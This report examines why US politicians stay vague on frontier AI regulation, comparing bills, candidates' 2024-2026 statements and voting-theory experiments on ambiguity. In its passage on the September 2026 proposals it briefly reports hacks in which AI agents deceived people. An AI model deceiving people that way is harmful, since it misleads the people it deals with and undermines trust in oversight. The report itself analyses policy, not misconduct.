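# Why politicians stay vague on AI regulation and what it costs oversight

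## What a specific position on AI regulation looks like

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. The sharpest disputes are over how far governments should check the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These checks are usually called oversight, whether legislatures, regulators or independent testers carry them out. Politicians in several countries now say they want more oversight. Candidates in American campaigns favor the word "guardrails", and many use it without saying which rules they would vote for.

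Political scientists use the term strategic ambiguity for deliberately leaving unclear which of several policies one would pursue. Its opposite is a specific position, a statement precise enough that an observer can tell whether a later vote or decision is consistent with it. Specific positions help voters hold officeholders accountable, which means making them explain what they did and rewarding or punishing them for it. Voters can hardly punish a broken promise if they cannot tell that anyone broke it. What counts as specific depends on what lawmakers could actually vote on, and by late 2026 they had many options.

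### Where the law stands in late 2026

The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Its most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill. A rival House outline, the SAFE AI Act, appeared on November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections. The White House issued an executive order in June that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety plans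 and incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European rules reach further than those of any US state because they can apply to smaller models and also count harms such as rights violations and large-scale manipulation. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, though its government took office in 2024 promising binding rules.

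### The choices in front of a lawmaker

The lightest duty is disclosure. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and largely lets them decide what it contains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. As California puts the law into effect, it still has to settle questions such as how detailed the plans must be.

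A stricter lawmaker can demand that someone other than the developer check the model or the plan. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make outside audits optional, and developers need only disclose whether they used one. Of the three state laws, only the Illinois one requires such audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a set computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy program before the models could be sold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

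Under licensing, a company needs official permission to build or release a model at all. OpenAI openly argued for this in 2023, by CSIS's account. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors and not the developers, so a candidate who says "licensing" could mean either. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves the matter for later: it would require a recommendation to Congress within 360 days, and licensing is one of the options that MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists for it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.)

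Liability determines who pays after something goes wrong. It differs from a fine, which goes to the government; SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Liability was part of the fight over SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to that controversy. The idea has since returned in the Senate draft that Stan reported on, which includes a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Negligence claims rest on duties of this kind.

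Whistleblower protection shields employees who report danger or lawbreaking. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and Illinois laws also require developers to tell staff about their rights and to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

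The most drastic option is to stop development, temporarily or permanently, and the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an example. Milder versions give officials the power to halt a single model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The federal proposals of 2026 revive the idea as a government power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

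A specific position also addresses preemption, which means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the bill's targets. The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum and let states add to it. In July 2025, senators voted 99-1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin was so wide, and the moratorium so broad, that nobody can infer from that vote how a given senator would vote on a narrower override.

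### One aim at four levels of precision

A candidate who wants to "make AI safe" can state that aim as a slogan, a policy direction, a named duty or a promise with a deadline.

| Level | What the candidate says | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slogan | "We need guardrails to make AI safe." | No vote on any current bill |
| 2. Direction | "Government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for frontier models." | Relying on voluntary commitments alone |
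| 3. Named duty | "Federal law should make the largest AI developers undergo an independent safety audit every year." | Treating a law that only requires disclosure as enough |
| 4. Pledge | "By December 31, 2027, I will vote for a bill that makes every developer spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years undergo a yearly independent audit. I will vote against any frontier AI bill without that duty." | A no vote, an abstention, or a vote for a frontier bill with no audit in it |

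The word "guardrails" doesn't identify a position on AI regulation, because politicians with opposite plans use it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that the SAFE AI Act "puts real guardrails on frontier models", in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Jacobs's bill would leave states free to go further than Congress, while Houchin's would stop them from doing so on the subjects it covers. Both positions are specific because each is tied to a document that anyone can read. A candidate who only promises guardrails could vote for either bill, or against both, without contradicting that promise.

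At the second level, a position rules out some options. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations urged Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable standards. A candidate who repeats that demand can no longer defend the June executive order as sufficient, since its scheme is voluntary, and would have trouble citing SB 53 as a model. But the candidate has not said what the standards would require, which companies would have to meet them or what would happen to a company that failed. The candidate could therefore still vote against every actual bill by saying it contained the wrong standards.

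A position becomes specific, in the sense defined above, at the third level, because everyone would know how the candidate ought to vote on an amendment to delete the audit. But "independent audit" can still mean either a check that a company follows its safety plan or a check that the plan is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains both. A "large" developer, with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would hire a third party each year to examine whether it follows its own published safety plan. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and the precautions are good enough. A developer with a weak plan could pass the first check by following it faithfully, provided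 the plan met the regulator's minimum requirements.

Only the fourth statement is a pledge, a public promise of a specific action or outcome whose fulfilment anyone can check. It still has gaps. Ordinary members do not decide which bills reach the floor, so if the leadership never calls a vote, the candidate has not broken the pledge. This could happen, since in late September 2026 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs. A promise to co-sponsor would close part of this gap, because a member can co-sponsor a bill without waiting for a vote. The example names a duty rather than a bill number because every pending bill dies when the current Congress ends in January 2027. It also omits state law, so the candidate has promised to vote for the audit even in a bill that voids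 California's statute.

Even a lawmaker who keeps a precisely worded pledge might still not know how strict the law would turn out to be. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans. Licensed verifiers would work to a benchmark requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which reasonable people could apply very differently.

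### Vagueness, silence and evasion

A statement is vague when its wording is consistent with several materially different votes, as with the slogan in the table. Strategic ambiguity is deliberate vagueness by a speaker who could be clearer. Silence means saying nothing on the subject, which leaves voters with only the party label and the record to go on. Evasion is responding to a question without answering it. A candidate who is asked about yearly audits and replies with a few sentences about beating China has evaded the question, even if every sentence is clear.

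Honest uncertainty is hard to tell from deliberate ambiguity because both can produce the same words. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was "studying possibly an executive order" so that powerful models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made participation voluntary. Hassett's remark doesn't show whether he was keeping options open on purpose, the administration had not yet decided, or it had a firmer plan that it later dropped.

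A politician who really is undecided can still be specific by committing to a way of finding out. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does roughly this. It postpones the choice of a permanent regime, but it requires testing in the meantime and sets a deadline for the recommendation. "I don't know yet whether we need licensing, but I will vote for mandatory testing that reports within a year" is a specific position because a later vote could contradict it.

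Changing position is different from being vague, because each statement or action may be clear when it happens. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock describes one such change by the Trump administration, which spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and then, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking ability in April 2026, ordered a program to evaluate such models before release. Critics could object to either stance, and they could see that it had changed. If a politician who has only ever asked for guardrails changes position in the same way, no one can point to the change.

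All these terms describe what the politician does, not how voters interpret it. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling treat ambiguity as a property of the statement and uncertainty as a state of the voter. Either can occur without the other. One voter may feel sure of what "guardrails" means when a candidate from their own party says it, while another may hear the full pledge and have no idea whether to believe it. This distinction lets a researcher vary the wording of a statement, hold everything else about the candidate fixed, and measure the effect on voters' beliefs and support.

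## How specific candidates have been on AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 most leading American candidates had nothing about AI on their campaign websites. By the autumn of 2026 possible presidential contenders were competing to be heard on it. It is harder to say whether they had also become more specific, because attempts to measure this used different methods. One group read websites, a news outlet asked politicians' offices a question, and a research firm counted posts and press releases.

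### Thirty campaign websites in 2024

The earliest count is the Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024). The Center, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to pass AI safety laws, checked the campaign websites of 30 candidates in late August 2024. They were the four presidential and vice-presidential nominees and 26 Senate candidates from 13 states that were battlegrounds or had open seats. A candidate got a red light if the site did not mention AI, a yellow light if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal, and a green light if it had at least one specific proposal on AI.

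According to the Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024), only four of the 30 candidates had a clear position on AI, and a majority never mentioned it. Silence was therefore more common than vagueness, since at most ten sites can have earned a yellow light for vague statements.

Four is probably too generous a figure for specific positions on frontier models. A green light required one proposal on anything to do with AI, so a plan to ban deepfakes in election advertising would have scored the same as a plan for yearly safety audits. The review could also have missed positions, since a senator who had sponsored an AI bill but left it off the campaign website would still have scored red. The total is slightly uncertain too. The Center counted each running mate separately but wrote of looking at the Harris and Trump campaign websites, so if each ticket had a single site, the reviewers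 read 28. None of this changes the broad result, and candidates said little about AI outside their websites either. AI came up once in that September's presidential debate, when Kamala Harris named it among the industries in which the United States should keep its lead over China, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024).

### The August 2026 survey

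By early 2026 some congressional candidates had made AI a main theme. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* highlighted four of them. Mallory McMorrow, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban cellphones in classrooms and stop chatbots from passing themselves off as licensed professionals. These proposals were specific, but they would not affect how companies develop or test frontier models. Luke Bronin, a House candidate in Connecticut, discussed retraining workers and using taxes to spread the wealth from AI. Axios mentioned frontier model safety only in the plan of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

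Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". In August Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats it saw as potential 2028 presidential contenders whether they supported the call. One answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. None endorsed it, and almost none criticized it. About half did not respond, among them Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary.

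Several of the others responded without answering. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that the technology should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical on it. The office of Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut pointed to an online post about his trip to Silicon Valley. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology. Axios did not identify the one person who answered directly. The closest it printed to an answer came from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who said "A pause is fine — but then what?" and then talked about energy supply.

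The survey shows little more than how these politicians handled one awkward question. Sanders's sentence leaves open which machines he meant, who would judge that humans cannot control them, and whether a law would enforce the halt. A yes would not have committed anyone to a particular bill. Someone who dodged the question might still have had a firm view on audits or licensing, which Axios did not ask about. Axios asked only Democrats, so the results cannot be used to compare the parties. A missing reply could mean a slow press office or a decision to stay quiet.

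### The September 2026 proposals

A few weeks later many of the same people had proposals. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites another X user's count of at least 22 elected officials who replied within a day with calls for legislation. All but three were Democrats. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also called for more government oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents had deceived people, according to the Associated Press article *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs".

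The table sorts the main statements from those ten days by the four levels of precision set out earlier. Most of the statements come from Beeton's and Colvin's accounts.

| Level | Who and when | What they proposed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slogan | Mike Rogers, Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, September 14 | Slow AI development so that government can put "stricter protocols and guardrails" in place | Who would slow it, under what rule and for how long |
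| 2. Direction | Chris Murphy, September 9 | A regulatory system that lets research continue safely | Every duty the system would contain |
| 2. Direction | Pete Buttigieg, September 13 | Federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation | Whether companies would need a license |
| 3. Named duty | Ro Khanna, September 9 | A federal agency, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, whistleblower protections | Which models, and the test for certification |
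| 3. Named duty | Abdul El-Sayed, Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, September 11 | A halt to frontier research, a new agency, conversion of AI companies into public benefit corporations | How long the halt would last and what counts as frontier research |
| 3. Named duty | Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, September 12 or 13 | Inspectors in frontier labs, legislation from Congress, an international treaty | What the legislation would say |
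| 3. Named duty | Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, September 17 | Federal rules requiring independent third-party oversight and more transparency | Which developers, and what the third party would check |
| 4. Pledge | Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, by September 18 | To introduce a bill the following week for a fund, paid into by AI companies, to support displaced workers | The size of the fund |

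Some of these placements are debatable. Rogers clearly wanted AI to move more slowly, which sounds like a direction, but a voluntary pause by the companies might have satisfied him, and he could have voted against any pending bill without contradicting his post. Ossoff could arguably be placed lower. He named a concrete measure, inspectors, but he presented his list as what "a capable president" would do, and one item on it was to demand legislation from Congress, which Ossoff could have drafted himself as a member.

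Khanna moved furthest. In August he answered a question about halting AI by mentioning the pope, and in September he wanted criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, which amounts to licensing. Voting for a bill that only required companies to publish safety plans would fall well short of that position, though it would not directly contradict it.

Shapiro's position is harder to test, since a governor has no vote in Congress. He conceded in his speech that the problem needed national and international leadership. He also wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*). Within Pennsylvania, he pointed to an executive order that governs the state's own use of generative AI but does not restrict the companies that build it.

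The only pledge in the table is Kelly's promise to introduce a bill, which concerns workers' incomes rather than the safety of frontier models. It was also the only statement with a date, so anyone could have checked by the end of September whether he had kept it. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called AI "a true existential threat" and urged Republican leaders to set up a select committee on it, which committed him to an inquiry but not to any rule that might result.

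The table covers candidates whom reporters wrote about because they had said something notable, so it leaves out those who stayed silent. Colvin found that AI was a less potent issue in many local races, where some candidates feared the kind of spending that helped defeat Bores in his congressional primary.

### Newsom's change of position

Newsom differed from the other candidates because he could act on AI as well as speak about it. He took a clear position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In the first half of 2026 he issued an executive order on AI that disappointed some union leaders. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, complained in Axios'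 *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that the order "says the right things, but it's just more research". In August he was among those who did not reply about Sanders's call.

He signed two laws about auditors on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. By Xinhua's description, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so a candidate who cited them as proof of support for mandatory audits would be overstating what they do.

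Newsom went further on September 18 with an order that told state agencies to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts how to make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

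Most of these proposals are named duties, at level 3, and they differ greatly from Newsom's position in his 2024 veto. But his office published them as recommendations, and he has not pledged to enact them. His term ends in January 2027, so the winner of November's race for governor will have to decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

### Where the 2028 figures stood by December

For Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates technology regulation, Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 X posts from accounts linked to 21 possible Democratic contenders and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office, all from January 1 to October 15, 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases. But "technology"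 covers more than AI, and the mentions clustered around data centers and phone bans in schools. The count also doesn't measure how specific the contenders were, since a release that names a bill counts the same as one that asks for guardrails.

*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published December 1 by the AI news publication Transformer, profiles eight leading figures for 2028: three Republicans (Vice President JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis) and five Democrats (Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Ossoff, Harris and Buttigieg). The "clear dividing lines" mentioned in its subtitle are fairly clear on the direction of each candidate's AI policy, but much less clear on the duties it would create.

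Vance has been consistent. At a Paris summit in February 2025, he listed keeping American leadership in AI and resisting excessive regulation among the administration's priorities. In September 2026, when company leaders asked for oversight, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse". According to Stokel-Walker, Vance worries that heavy rules would help China and let the biggest companies shut out smaller rivals. This is a level 2 position. It rules out, or nearly rules out, a broad licensing regime. But it doesn't show whether he would sign the FRONTIER Act as president, because the bill's supporters and opponents could both claim to be resisting excessive regulation.

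DeSantis, the governor of Florida, disagrees with Trump on who should regulate AI. Mills and Curi rank him among the most vocal Republicans on state regulation, so he would presumably find it hard to support a sweeping federal override of state laws. His position on who should regulate gives little indication of what he would want a state law to require of a frontier developer.

Among the Democrats, Ossoff and Buttigieg had moved from general concern to the September proposals above, while Harris had talked more about AI in recent months after ignoring Axios's question in August. Ocasio-Cortez had called for significant regulation of AI companies and protection for workers who lose their jobs. Her most precise commitment, to a moratorium on building data centers, was recent. In December 2025 her spokesperson declined to say whether she supported one, according to Axios's *Democrats' divide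 over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025), but by August 2026 she was leading the moratorium bill in the House.

The Democrats still had no common plan in late November. Cooper and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target*, reported for the Associated Press that many were "still feeling around for the right message". They did speak nearly in unison that week about one executive, Jensen Huang. Trump had pressed the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate him as chief executive, and they called his return a threat to national security.

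### Data centers and frontier safety

Candidates were much more willing to name a policy on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centers, and most Democrats whom reporters asked at the time rejected the idea. By August 2026, Rogers supported a one-year moratorium. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium", and Stacy Garrity, the Republican running for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause".

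Rogers offers the clearest comparison because he took positions on data centers and frontier AI within weeks of each other in the same race. On data centers, he specified what he would act on, what he would do and for how long, which was one year. On frontier AI, he wanted a slowdown, followed by stricter protocols and guardrails. If he became a senator, voters could check one vote to see whether he had kept his position on data centers, but no single vote would show whether he had kept his position on frontier AI. His opponent, El-Sayed, was an exception to this pattern and was about as concrete on frontier research as anyone in either party.

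Calls for a moratorium were not always precise. Acton's version depends on its conditions, and a pause without a stated length could last a month or a decade. Kelly's spokesperson told Axios that there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them", which leaves open how a community would refuse. Even so, in the August survey, the possible presidential candidates said far more about data centers than about Sanders's call. Khanna wanted construction to pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey both cited a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs.

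Kentucky is a smaller example from early 2026. Every candidate the Lexington Herald-Leader interviewed, Republican or Democrat, supported communities that did not want data centers nearby. They split on other AI questions, including preemption. Charles Booker and Pamela Stevenson opposed it, while Logan Forsythe, a Lexington lawyer, said he could accept it under a different president but did not trust the Trump administration to write the rules. Forsythe's answer is informative because he named the condition on which his vote would change.

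Officials and voters were also making decisions about data centers. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest ones, and by the end of October it was the only state to have done so. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, and 40 went against the industry.

Colvin described a September 16 rally in New York's 17th congressional district, which has one of the state's closest House races. The rally came eight days after Coxon's resignation, while national figures were issuing their plans for frontier AI. The crowd cheered when the Democratic candidate, Cait Conley, vowed to ban data centers, but nobody directly mentioned AI itself or its risks.

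## How voters respond to a vague position

Mike Rogers was much vaguer about frontier AI than about data centers in his Michigan Senate race. Whether that vagueness hurt him depends on how voters judge a candidate whose position is unclear. Political scientists have a simple model of that judgment, and since 2007 they have tested it on several thousand people. The experiments described here dealt with public spending, left-right ideology, Dutch policy disputes and, in one case, colored balls. None concerned AI, so they apply to AI regulation only by analogy.

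### The spatial model and the vague candidate

The spatial model of voting treats policies as points on a line. Each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and prefers the candidate closer to it. In the usual version, dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, so a voter with ideal point v assigns a candidate at p the value -(v - p)².

Suppose the line measures how strict a candidate would be with frontier developers, from 0 (no rules at all) to 10 (a permanent ban on new frontier models). A voter at 5 might want yearly independent audits. To this voter, a candidate at 7 is worth -4 and a candidate at 8 is worth -9. These values matter only in comparison with each other.

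*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) represents a candidate who won't name a point as a lottery over policies, with a probability attached to each policy the candidate might pursue. The voter works out how good or bad each policy would be and takes the average. If m is the mean of the possible policies and s² is their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, the average is -(v - m)² - s². The first term is a penalty for distance and the second is a penalty for spread. There are no other terms because deviations above and below the mean cancel out in the average.

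If a vague candidate is equally likely to end up at 6, 7 or 8, the voter at 5 would lose 1, 4 or 9, an average of 4.67, so this candidate is worth -4.67. The voter prefers this candidate to one firmly at 8 but would rather have one firmly at 7.

The penalty for vagueness is small here. The voter would value a precise candidate at about 7.16 as much as the vague one, so being unclear across three points hurts a candidate no more than moving a sixth of a point away from the voter. The penalty rises quickly as the range widens. A candidate equally likely to land on any whole number from 4 to 10 still averages 7 but is worth -8 to the voter, about the same as a precise candidate at 7.8.

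These results depend on the squared loss, which makes the voter risk-averse, so a bad surprise hurts more than an equally large good surprise helps. Other voters could weigh risk differently, and some may not believe the stated odds. The table keeps the voter at 5 and the same two candidates, and changes only how the voter judges them. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| How the voter judges | Precise candidate at 7 | Vague candidate at 6, 7 or 8 | Preference |
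|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse: loss is the square of the distance | -4 | -4.67 | Precise |
| Risk-neutral: loss is the distance itself | -2 | -2 | None |
| Risk-seeking: loss is the square root of the distance | -1.41 | -1.38 | Vague |
| Risk-averse, but expects the vague candidate to lean the voter's way (odds of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6) | -4 | -3.33 | Vague |

The last row shows the effect of wishful reading. The voter is as cautious as in the first row but assumes that a candidate from their own party probably means 6 rather than 8. This moves the expected position by only a third of a point, but that is enough to reverse the voter's choice.

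Shepsle was mostly interested in risk-seeking voters. If an incumbent is firmly at 5 and a challenger is equally likely to end up at 2 or 8, then under the square-root rule a voter at 8 loses 1.73 with the incumbent and an average of 1.22 with the challenger. The same is true of a voter at 2, so both vote for the challenger even though they want opposite policies. With squared losses, both would stay with the incumbent. Bräuninger and Giger (2016), in *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition*, sum up Shepsle's condition: in a two-candidate race, vagueness helps a candidate only if a majority of voters are willing to gamble over policies near the median voter's position. That condition is demanding, and many later researchers simply assumed that voters are risk-averse.

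### Page's alternative: changing the subject

Benjamin Page doubted that voters like gambles and thought the lottery theory could explain only some kinds of vagueness. In *The Theory of Political Ambiguity* (1976) he proposed that candidates are vague about policy because they want voters to think about something else. Specific policies divide people, so a candidate can avoid giving anyone a reason to object by campaigning on goals everyone shares, such as peace, prosperity and honesty in government. In Page's model, candidates do better by putting all their emphasis on such goals than by putting some of it on a definite but divisive stand, whatever voters think about risk.

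On this theory, a politician who answers a question about audits by talking about beating China wants voters to stop thinking about audits, not to guess at an audit policy. Page conceded that candidates don't fully control the subject and usually have to say something about divisive issues. The rush of AI proposals in September 2026 fits that concession, since events had put frontier safety in the news whether or not candidates wanted it there.

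Basu and Knowles (2025), in *The revelation incentive for issue engagement in campaigns*, add a reason for parties to speak up even without pressure to do so. In their model, voters dislike not knowing where a party stands on an issue they care about. Some emphasis on the issue can therefore win votes even if only a minority shares the party's position, because that minority learns the party is on its side. A candidate who wants mandatory licensing of frontier models might gain from saying so if the people who agree care a lot and would otherwise be unsure where the candidate stands.

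Page also doubted that wishful reading wins votes. Supporters may imagine that a vague candidate agrees with them, but opponents may imagine that the candidate disagrees, and the two effects could cancel out. This was a guess about psychology that no experiment tested for three decades.

### The Tomz and Van Houweling experiment

Election surveys could not settle whether vagueness helps or hurts candidates. Candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that will tolerate it, and voters learn more about candidates they already like, so clarity and votes could be correlated for several reasons. Earlier survey studies reached opposite conclusions. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, avoided the problem by inventing candidates and randomly varying whether their positions were vague.

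In August 2007 a polling firm surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults for the study. Each respondent first chose a position on government services from seven options, from a large increase to a large decrease. Respondents then saw two candidates. One took an exact position on the same scale, such as a medium increase. The other wanted to increase (or decrease) services "but did not say how much", which the screen showed as a bracket over three of the seven options. The wording neither praised nor criticized the vague candidate. Half the respondents saw candidates with letters for names, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican. Most people judged two or three pairs, which gave 2,540 choices.

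The informative cases are ties, where the voter is as far from the precise candidate as from the middle of the vague candidate's range. A tie happens when the voter is midway between the candidates or when both candidates are centered on the same point.

| Situation | Vague candidate's share, no party labels | Vague candidate's share, party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate nearer by 4 points or more | 4% | 0% |
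| Precise candidate nearer by 1 point | 22% | 24% |
| Tie: both centered on the same point | 32% | 50% |
| Tie: voter midway between the two | 64% | 62% |
| Average of the two kinds of tie | 48% | 56% |
| Vague candidate nearer by 1 point | 79% | 72% |
| Vague candidate nearer by 4 points or more | 94% | 98% |

Distance clearly mattered most. Vagueness made no difference on average, and across all situations the vague candidate won exactly half the choices, with or without labels. In unlabeled ties, the vague candidate won 32% of choices when both candidates were on the same point and 64% in the other kind of tie. The 48% average for unlabeled ties weights the two kinds equally, but the design produced more same-point ties, so the average slightly overstates the vague candidate's share.

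The midway ties most closely resemble a real two-party race, because a centrist voter usually has one candidate on each side. Someone who wanted services kept the same might have faced a precise candidate two steps away in one direction and a vague one in the other who could be one, two or three steps away. As in the worked example, a risk-averse voter should choose the precise candidate, but nearly two-thirds chose the vague one.

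When both candidates were centered on the same point, the vague one did badly without labels. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that respondents took the vague description as a hint of criticism, because vagueness was the only difference between the two. In some of these pairs, the shared point was also the voter's ideal point, so the precise candidate offered exactly what the voter wanted and the vague one could only be worse. Even so, 25% chose the vague candidate without labels and 40% with them. Neither a taste for risk nor optimism can explain these choices. Careless answers would account for some of them, and some people may like a candidate who seems flexible.

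When candidates had no party labels, respondents who said they avoided risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. The effect was about the same for respondents who felt extremely sure of their own position, though that estimate is less statistically certain. Adding party labels shrank both effects.

Party labels made people hopeful about vague candidates from their own party. Tomz and Van Houweling showed each person a vague candidate and asked where the candidate would end up. When the candidate was from their own party, people guessed a position 0.32 of a step closer to their own than the middle of the range, about the same as the shift that reversed the choice in the worked example. When the candidate was from the other party, they guessed 0.11 of a step further away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Page had expected hope and suspicion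 to cancel out, but they did not in this experiment.

To see whether this changed votes, Tomz and Van Houweling showed the same people matching pairs of candidates, with and without a vague one. Vagueness gained a candidate a net 5.3 points among members of the candidate's own party and neither gained nor lost support among members of the other party. The 5.3-point gain comes from only 114 comparisons, in which seven people switched to the vague candidate and one switched away. Across all the labeled comparisons, the net gain was 2.1 points. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and the safest reading is that this kind of vagueness did not hurt the candidate.

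The vague candidate in Tomz and Van Houweling's study always ruled out part of the scale, and in the first round always gave a direction. They found that real candidates often talk this way. In the 2007-2008 presidential debates, 41% of statements about the level of taxes gave a direction without an amount, and about 1% gave neither. They warned that voters might shun a totally vague candidate, and might respond differently on complex issues such as health care reform or global warming.

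### The German replication

Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, tested that warning. Callander and Wilson (2008) point out that economists now use "risk" for what Shepsle called ambiguity, where the voter knows the possible outcomes and their odds. Real voters rarely know the outcomes or the odds, so Tiemann repeated the American experiment and added parties whose possible positions the voter had to guess. The 1,593 German respondents, surveyed in February 2021, placed themselves on a left-right scale from 1 to 11 and chose between parties labelled only A and B.

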